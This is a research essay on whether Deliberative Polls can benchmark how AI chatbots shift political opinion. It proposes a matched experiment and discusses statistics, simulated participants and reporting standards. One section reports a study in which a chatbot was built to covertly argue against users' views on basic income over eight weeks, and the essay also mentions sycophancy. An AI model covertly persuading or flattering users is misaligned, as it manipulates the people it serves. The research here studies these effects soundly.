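Random assignment seems to help outside Deliberative Polls as well. At town hall meetings where organisers randomly assigned people to discussion tables, researchers found patterns of persuasion that did not fit group polarisation. But mixed membership, balanced information and moderation usually come together, so these comparisons don't show how much each contributes. Friends with mixed politics but no moderator might do worse than a Deliberative Poll, and like-minded people with a moderator might do better than the Colorado groups.

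### Briefing, private thought or talk?

Discussion may deserve less credit for changing people's attitudes than its defenders suggest. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Goodin and Niemeyer examined an Australian citizens' jury on an environmental issue. A citizens' jury is a small panel that hears evidence and then tries to reach a recommendation. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer call much of what happened in the information phase "deliberation within", meaning that jurors weighed the arguments in their own heads.

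The reflection experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* had a similar pattern, in that talking with a chatbot led people to do some of their rethinking earlier. Before any discussion, 30.1 per cent of people who had talked with the chatbot changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0 per cent of those who wrote down their thoughts and 17.4 per cent of those who watched an unrelated video.

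Private thought is not always a good substitute for group discussion. In the same experiment, people who wrote down their thoughts became slightly more extreme than those who watched the video (d = 0.14), as Mercier and Sperber's theory that solitary reasoning is lazy would predict.

Fishkin and colleagues cite contrary evidence from two studies that separated the parts of a Deliberative Poll. In those studies, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. The Australian study also covers just one jury, and its information phase came before the discussion, so jurors who had already reconsidered their views had less left to change when the discussion began.

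Both findings could be right. People may skim and forget a briefing that comes in the post, but jurors listen to evidence knowing they will soon have to defend an opinion to people who disagree. That is one of the conditions under which Kunda expected people to aim for accuracy. Much of the effect of discussion might therefore come from expecting it, before anyone speaks. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same briefing, telling only half of them to expect a discussion, and measuring their opinions before it takes place.

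Why participants change their minds affects what a Deliberative Poll can be a standard for. If they do so mostly because of the information they receive, the poll's authority depends largely on the committee that checks the briefing, and a chatbot that shifts opinion differently may simply have chosen different facts. If they do so mostly because they hear from opponents, a chatbot might match the average shift but leave out the contact with opponents that made the process fair.

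### Would a second sample move the same way?

A standard should also be repeatable. If another random sample had gone to Dallas, its members would have brought different experiences to the discussions, and some opinions might have changed in different ways.

The size of a shift gives a rough idea of how far to trust its direction. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 3 points on the 0–10 scale and, because people in the same group influence one another, 523 participants provide only as much information as 240 independent people. The average change then has a standard error of 3 / √240, or about 0.19. If the true shift were 0.2 points, about 15 per cent of repeated polls would show a shift in the opposite direction, but almost none would if the true shift were 1 point.

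Repeating a poll with the same briefing tests only whether a different sample of people changes the result. To find out whether the result depends on the organisers, a second team would have to write its own briefing, choose its own experts and train its own moderators.

There is little direct evidence on either kind of repeat. In the late 1990s, several Texas electricity companies held separate Deliberative Polls with their own customers about future power supplies. Opinion shifted in much the same direction across these polls, with customers becoming more willing to pay extra for renewable energy. Because the companies worked with the same researchers in the same state, the polls are better evidence about sampling than about briefings.

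The reflection experiment is another partial test, because it had more than 120 groups in each of its three conditions. The direction of opinion change did not differ between the conditions. On average, people moved toward opposing Medicaid work requirements and police use of live facial recognition, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale for each, and their views on funding for public broadcasters hardly changed. But everyone had read the same short briefing, and the discussions lasted only ten minutes.

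The analysis of 21 polls found little homogenisation, polarisation or domination, and the levels were similar across countries and between online and face-to-face events. This shows that the process behaves consistently, but not that two polls on the same question would reach the same answer. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* asks whether online groups with an AI-assisted moderator can reproduce some of the effects of meeting in person. Such groups are much cheaper to run, so organisers could afford to hold the same poll twice with independent briefings.

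### Which discussions and which questions

Everyday political talk is not a good standard, because people mostly talk with those who already agree with them. But it may still be the right baseline for the practical question of whether a chatbot leaves someone better informed than the conversation with friends that it replaced. A chatbot could do that and still fall well short of a Deliberative Poll.

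A discussion is a more credible standard if its members disagree at the start, receive information that both sides have checked, have a moderator who protects quieter speakers, and don't have to reach a verdict. Organisers should also publish how long different kinds of people spoke and whether the group moved toward the views of its advantaged members. Of the formats supported by good evidence, the Deliberative Poll comes closest to meeting these conditions.

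Even then, group discussion is a better standard for some questions than for others. When a question has a known answer, researchers should use that answer as the standard, since groups can do very well on a logic puzzle and still fail to pool the facts in a hidden profile. A poll's result is out of date if the important facts have changed since the poll. Hewitt and colleagues also limit the claim that deliberation brings parties together. They apply it to complex policy matters, as opposed to symbolic issues bound up with people's identities. The most suitable questions are about policies with real trade-offs that most people have not thought about much.

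In Dallas, for example, support for baby bonds fell from 62 to 21 per cent among Democrats, and Republicans, who already opposed the idea, became more opposed. If a chatbot made people markedly more favourable to baby bonds, it would be worth finding out what it had told them about the cost. On repealing the estate tax, by contrast, Democrats moved by 0.06 points and Republicans by 0.24. If a chatbot moved opinion on that proposal slightly in either direction, it would not have departed from any reliable standard.

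## How to make the two conditions alike

Even if a Deliberative Poll is a good standard, comparing it with a chatbot is fair only if the two conditions are otherwise similar. In *DeliberationBench*, however, Hewitt and colleagues compared ten-minute chats, which people had at home for a small payment, with events that had moderated groups and expert panels. The oldest event took place in 2019, about six years before the release of GPT-5, one of the models in the chats. If opinion moves differently in the two conditions, any of these differences could be the reason.

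Researchers disagree about how many of the differences between the two conditions to remove. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people across many abilities, recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. That works for a test taken alone, but it is less useful for a group discussion, because the other participants are part of what the researcher wants to test.

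Which differences to remove also depends on what the researcher wants to know. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human typing speed, its lead over coached debaters disappeared. That result is important for judging whether the AI argues better than people do, but irrelevant to what a campaign could do with a chatbot, because no campaign would slow its chatbot down.

A reasonable rule is to equalise anything an organiser could give to both conditions without changing what they are. For example, a chatbot user can read the same briefing as a discussion group, but can't be interrupted by someone from a different background without joining a group.

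| Difference | What to do about it |
|---|---|
| Minutes spent | Equalise |
| Words read | Leave free, but count them |
| Briefing | Equalise |
| Access to experts | Give everyone the same written answers from experts |
| Assigned role | Equalise: give nobody a position to defend |
| Payment | Equalise |
| Willingness to take part | Equalise, by assigning people after they agree to any condition |
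| Date | Equalise |
| Knowing that the partner is an AI | Tell people the truth, and vary the label in a separate test |

Sessions of equal length can still require different amounts of effort. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared political conversations with an AI to a writing task, and participants rated the mental load at 7.02 out of 9 for the conversations and 6.41 for the writing. Asking participants to rate their effort at the end of each session would show such differences.

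Word counts are harder to equalise than time. The slowed AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment matched human message length, but it averaged 6.4 turns per conversation, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters. The AI wrote about 51 words per message and the debaters about 61, so each conversation contained roughly 330 words from the AI or 290 from the debater. In a group, the AI's speed advantage could vanish. A debater typed about 34 words a minute, so nine people typing at that pace could produce about 300 words a minute, which is more than most people can read comfortably. Forcing a group and a chatbot to produce the same amount of text would make both conversations artificial, so it is better to record how much text each listener received.

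The AI and the human group should get the same instructions about persuasion, which for this comparison means that neither is told to persuade. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* varied whether GPT-5.1 debated people or looked for common ground with them, and whether its tone was adversarial or collaborative. It found that the design of the dialogue affected how people came to feel about the opposing side. Equal instructions still leave a difference, because people in a mixed group argue for opinions they actually hold. In an additional condition, the model could play an opponent. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) did something similar by separately varying which party a chatbot seemed to belong to and whether it agreed with the participant. In a human group, party and agreement usually go together, so a researcher can't tell whether people respond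 to the argument or to the party of the person making it.

Researchers should pay participants the same amount for attending in every condition. A bonus for changing other people's minds would turn group members into advocates. Researchers can offer a bonus for correct answers to factual questions, as long as everyone gets the same offer.

Most people who use a chatbot know that it is one, so participants in a test of ordinary use should be told too. Hiding this would help researchers find out why a chat works, but it would mean deceiving people, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that labelling the chatbot as AI makes little difference.

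### Eight weeks of hints and one open conversation

It is easy to misjudge how much persuasion people receive. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with web search and other features of commercial products. Registered voters in three US states used it for four weeks, and the researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three conditions for the next eight weeks. They paid every participant for having at least ten conversations a week.

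1. In the covert condition, the chatbot argued against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening.
2. In the control condition, people used the ordinary chatbot.
3. In the open condition, people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

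Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects amounted to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in the share of people taking the chatbot's side. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance.

Although the covert condition lasted eight weeks, it delivered a smaller dose of persuasion than the open conversation. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of people in the covert condition never encountered it. When it came up, the sentences naming it typically totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The third of participants whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78. At 54 words each, that is roughly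 100 and 40 words respectively over the eight weeks.

A smaller dose doesn't explain the whole difference. After adjusting for people who never had a persuasive conversation, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, which is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People with more openings also didn't change their views more than people with fewer. A passing mention may be much less convincing than a sustained argument.

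The timing of the survey also favoured the open conversation. People rated basic income minutes after that conversation, whereas the covert mentions could have been weeks old. Among people who had brought up money or work within a day of the final survey, the adjusted effect of the covert mentions was 0.14, about two fifths of the open conversation's. People chose when to raise these topics, so this comparison isn't randomised, but it suggests that some of the covert effect had faded before the survey.

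A matched experiment can measure how far a conversation with an AI or a human group discussion moves people, but researchers need data on everyday behaviour to learn how often either takes place. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with its Claude models in the last week of September 2026. Hardly anyone attends a Deliberative Poll either.

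### One pool of people and six conditions

An experiment that randomly assigned people from one pool to either a discussion group or a private chat could run online as follows.

1. Researchers recruit 6,000 adults who agree to attend a 90-minute session whichever condition they get. Everyone rates several proposals on one policy topic and answers factual questions about it.
2. Everyone spends 20 minutes reading. Five sixths of them read a briefing on the policy that supporters and opponents have both checked, with written answers from opposing experts to common questions. The rest read an equally long text on something unrelated.
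3. Only then does the software assign people to a conversation, which lasts an hour. Keeping the assignment secret until this point means that people who expect to meet opponents don't read the briefing more carefully than the others.
4. Everyone answers the same questions again at the end, and after one month and six months.

Each of the six conditions has 1,000 people, and all six run on the same days.

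| Condition | Reading | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed group | Policy | Ten people who disagree discuss the policy |
| Like-minded group | Policy | Ten people on the same side discuss the policy |
| One model | Policy | One person discusses the policy with one AI model |
| Several models | Policy | One person discusses the policy with three different models in the same chat |
| Briefing alone | Policy | An unrelated subject |
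| Unrelated talk | Unrelated | An unrelated subject |

In the last two conditions, half the people talk in groups of ten and half talk with a model, in case the form of the conversation affects how people answer. The difference between these two conditions is the effect of the briefing. Subtracting it from the results of the first four conditions shows what each kind of conversation adds. Earlier studies of deliberation could rarely separate the effect of the conversation from that of the briefing.

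If people who talk with one model change as people in like-minded groups do, and not as people in mixed groups do, sycophancy becomes a more plausible explanation for the *DeliberationBench* results. The like-minded groups may not become more extreme, even though those in Colorado did. In *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe compared like-minded and mixed groups deciding how to share money, and found that deliberation moderated people's preferences, contrary to expectations of polarisation.

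Two practical problems could make the conditions differ despite random assignment. People without a clear opinion can't join a like-minded group, so researchers should either exclude them from every condition or compare the like-minded groups only with people in the other conditions who had a clear opinion. Groups also can't start until ten people arrive, and some people will leave while they wait. If researchers dropped those people from the analysis, the discussion groups would end up with more patient people than the chats. Assigning people after they log in reduces this problem, and researchers should still count anyone who leaves early in their assigned condition.

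Participants' pay for the sessions would total £108,000 at £12 an hour, the rate Hackenburg and colleagues paid ordinary crowd workers. An automated moderator like the one on the Stanford platform would keep other costs down.

Because researchers disagree about what counts as good influence, the experiment should measure all of the following:

- net change, gross change, spread and the partisan gap for each proposal;
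- accuracy and Brier scores on factual questions that supporters and opponents chose together;
- the error of the average estimate on a few numerical questions, comparing each group of ten with ten randomly chosen chat users, so that the crowds are the same size;
- the Deliberative Reason Index, and how well people can state the other side's best reasons;
- the accuracy of the claims people heard and the use of manipulative techniques, counted in the same way for humans and models.

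The follow-up surveys should repeat everything that doesn't depend on the transcripts. Persuasive effects often fade, but not always at the same rate. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. The effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 after three weeks, so more than half remained. If the effects of mixed groups and chats faded at different rates, the one with the larger effect on the day could have the smaller effect six months later.

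Results by party, prior knowledge and starting view also matter, because an average can hide whose views changed. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48 per cent of listeners who initially opposed their assigned position supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with different groups of human persuaders. A similar result here could mean that the AI explained the other side well or that it wore people down. The factual questions would help to distinguish between these explanations.

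### Why 1,000 people in groups count as 526

People who have spent an hour in the same discussion tend to give similar answers afterwards, because they heard the same arguments. Each extra member of a group therefore provides less new information than an extra person who chatted alone. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in people's answers that comes from differences between groups. With groups of size m, the design effect is

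design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With groups of ten and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 1,000 people in the mixed groups then provide as much information about the average as 1,000 / 1.9, or about 526, independent people. Using groups of five would raise that number to about 714.

Nobody knows the correct value of ρ in advance. *Accounting for Context in Randomized Trials after Assignment* (Brown, Hedeker and colleagues, 2022) cites a review that found an average of only about 0.01 in psychology and public health trials. At that value, the 1,000 people would count as 917. But members of a discussion group are there to influence one another, so it is safer to assume a higher value.

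Ignoring the groups in the analysis can make chance differences look real. In Brown and colleagues' simulations, people in one condition received a treatment in groups of 40, and those in the other were on their own. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, an analysis that ignored the groups found an effect where none existed roughly 25 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5. For groups of ten, a similar calculation gives about 10 per cent.

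Treating the chat users as though they were also in groups would be wrong too. Candlish, Teare and colleagues (2018), in *Appropriate statistical methods for analysing partially nested randomised controlled trials*, recommend a model for trials with groups in only one condition:

y = β + θt + t(u + e) + (1 − t)r

Here y is a person's answer, and t is 1 for someone in a discussion group and 0 for someone who chatted alone. β is the average for chat users, and θ is the difference the researcher wants to estimate. Everyone in a discussion group shares that group's value of u. The terms e and r are individual differences, which can be larger in one condition than in the other. Candlish and colleagues found that this model worked well in general, but no model was reliable with only three to six small groups and a low intraclass correlation. An experiment with 100 mixed groups would have more than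 enough groups to avoid that problem.

Suppose individual changes on a proposal have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 0–100 scale. The difference between the mixed groups and the people who chatted with one model then has a standard error of √(400/526 + 400/1,000), or about 1.1 points. With 6,000 people in total, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. To have the same chance of detecting that this difference varies between two halves of the sample, such as Republicans and Democrats, it would have to be about 6 points larger in one half than in the other. Researchers should therefore choose a few subgroups in advance and treat findings in any others as hypotheses to test in the next experiment.

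### Thousands of users are still a sample of one model

That calculation treats the chat users as independent, which is right if the question is about the particular model they used but wrong if it is about AI in general. Brown and colleagues illustrate the problem with two US states. A survey of 10,000 people in each state can show accurately whether the states differ. But if only one state introduces a health programme, the survey can't show whether the programme caused the difference, because the sample for that question is just two states, which might have differed anyway.

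A model is like a state in this example. Its users all encounter the same training, habits of emphasis and mistakes, so adding users only makes the estimate of that model's effect more precise. Suppose the average effects of different models vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. A study of one model with a million users would measure that model's effect almost exactly, but would still have a standard error of 2 points as an estimate of a typical model's effect. With six models, the standard error falls to 2 / √6, or about 0.8 points.

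The one-model condition should randomly assign each person to one of six models from different companies, and the several-models condition should draw its trios from the same six. The two conditions then differ in how many models a person hears from, not in which models took part. Once the analysis allows for variation between models, the smallest difference from mixed groups that the experiment could reliably detect rises from about 3 points to almost 4. That figure is optimistic because models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so six of them may provide less information than six independent models would. The results would also describe only the model versions in use during the month of the experiment.

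The human side has a similar problem. If all 100 mixed groups read the same briefing, the study has a real sample of groups but only one briefing. Using two independently written briefings, each given to half the people in every condition that reads about the policy, would at least show whether the results depend heavily on who wrote the briefing.

### How noise hides a match

Researchers may also want to know whether chats and mixed groups move opinion on the same proposals in the same direction, as *DeliberationBench* did. Random error in the average shifts makes any such match look weaker than it is. The reliability of a set of shifts is the share of the variation between proposals that reflects real differences and not chance. The correlation a researcher should expect to see is

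observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one set × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.3, or 0.44. A reader who didn't correct that figure for unreliability would conclude that chats and discussions had rather little in common.

To estimate reliability, researchers can split the people in a condition into two random halves and correlate the shifts in one half with those in the other. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full set is 2h / (1 + h), so halves that correlate at 0.43 imply a reliability of 0.60. Members of the same discussion group must stay together in one half, since splitting them would put the same discussion in both halves and make the shifts look too reliable.

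Dividing the observed correlation by √0.3 recovers the 0.8 but also magnifies the uncertainty. With 30 independent proposals, an observed correlation of 0.44 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.69. The correction widens the interval to 0.17 to 1.26, which rules out very little, since no correlation can exceed 1. One topic might have only five or ten proposals, so this part of the comparison would require repeating the experiment on several topics.

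The control group can cause the opposite error. If researchers subtract the same control group's changes from both the chat shifts and the discussion shifts, any chance movement in the control group enters both sets and makes them look more alike than they are. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the control group at random and using one half for each condition.

It also helps to compare the mixed groups with a second set of mixed groups. With a reliability of 0.6, the two sets would correlate at only 0.6 even if discussion always had the same true effects. A chatbot that correlated at 0.44 with the mixed groups would look much better against 0.6 than against 1.

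### Can language models play the participants?

Replacing the 6,000 people with language models would cost far less, which is also the appeal of Hewitt and colleagues' plan to simulate chatbot users. But so far, simulated groups have been poor predictors of how real groups behave.

The most direct test used a real Deliberative Poll from 2017, in which a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0 per cent at the start, 59.3 per cent after they had studied the issue and 59.2 per cent after a three-day discussion. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave each of 498 simulated citizens the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real survey respondent, and ran the exercise with six models.

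The simulated citizens' initial support for resuming ranged from 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the model. After three rounds of discussion it was between 31 and 49 per cent, so every model produced a majority for stopping, while the real panel favoured resuming. When Jang and colleagues hid the other citizens' messages, so that each citizen saw only its own, the results differed by at most 9 points. Much of what looked like persuasion in the transcripts would apparently have happened without any discussion. The simulated citizens got short summaries instead of presentations and had no experts to question, but that can't explain why their starting opinions were wrong.

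Simulated groups can also agree too much. On Wason's card puzzle, Shao's simulated groups reached full agreement more often than the human groups did. Some of this gap arose because about a fifth of the real participants never posted a message, whereas almost all the agents did. But the simulated groups still reached full agreement far more often when Shao looked only at the 45 groups in which every person had spoken.

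Models' tendency to agree too much varies, so a correction that worked for one task or setting could make results worse in another. In a comparison with only 20 students discussing the ethics of using AI in hiring, Shao's simulated participants held on to their opinions more stubbornly than the real students. The effect of discussion also varied with the model's settings. Hiding the other agents' messages cut full agreement on the card puzzle from 87 to 31 per cent in the model's ordinary chat mode, but only from 100 to 91 per cent in its reasoning mode.

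More structured simulations may do better. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) represented a listener's opinion as a network of connected beliefs and updated the probabilities after each message. A judge scored how human the conversations looked, giving this listener 81 out of 100, real people 80 and an ordinary simulated listener 65. But the judge was a language model, and a simulated listener can look human without accurately predicting what a particular person will believe. Moore and colleagues also found that changing the simulated listener changed how models ranked on persuasiveness, so the choice of listener could also distort a comparison between AI and human discussion.

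Simulations are still worth running before the real experiment. They can reveal confusing questions and faulty software. Jang and colleagues suggest using them to bring out arguments and perspectives, which could help the people writing a briefing notice what they have left out. But simulations shouldn't be used to estimate any of the effects the experiment is meant to measure.

### What to report about the human side

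Studies that compare AI with people often give too little detail about the people. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that only 146 of 451 papers on language-model benchmarks gave any human result for comparison. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on tests for models that interpret images. Of the 49 that gave a human result, only one reported how long the people had to answer. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model outperformed people only because the people had too little time.

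Wei and colleagues published recommendations for such human baselines in 2025. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, draws on them. Researchers should recruit enough people, ideally after calculating how many they need, without favouring one kind of participant. They should report human and AI results with comparable statistics and margins of error, and disclose any difference between the human and AI tests. Under the standard, researchers should also report how much time participants had and used, what resources they could consult and what motivated them to try.

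Hackenburg and colleagues come close to meeting these requirements, and the details they disclose affect how their results should be read. By the time of their second experiment, the coached debaters had done about 16 hours of paid preparation and 7 hours of live practice. The professional canvassers earned far more per hour but had no paid preparation and no practice on the platform. The canvassers' results therefore show how experienced canvassers perform in an unfamiliar format, and they might have done better with the debaters' training.

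A list designed for individual test-takers leaves out a lot about discussion groups. Researchers should also publish the number of groups, the range of starting opinions in each, how the moderator worked, how evenly people spoke and how many left early. For both the chats and the groups, they should report the words each listener read or heard about the policy. The same table should include the exact model versions and instructions so that others can repeat the AI half of the experiment.

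Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should also publish which outcome will decide each comparison and how large a difference would matter. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI evaluations, includes questions about how researchers chose their sample size, which hypotheses they specified in advance and how they dealt with results that depend on one another. Ten outcomes and five comparisons between conditions would mean 50 tests, and two or three would probably look significant by chance even if every condition had the same effect. Without a published plan, researchers could report only the outcomes that favoured the side they preferred, such as the spread of opinions for the chatbot or the quiz for the discussion groups.
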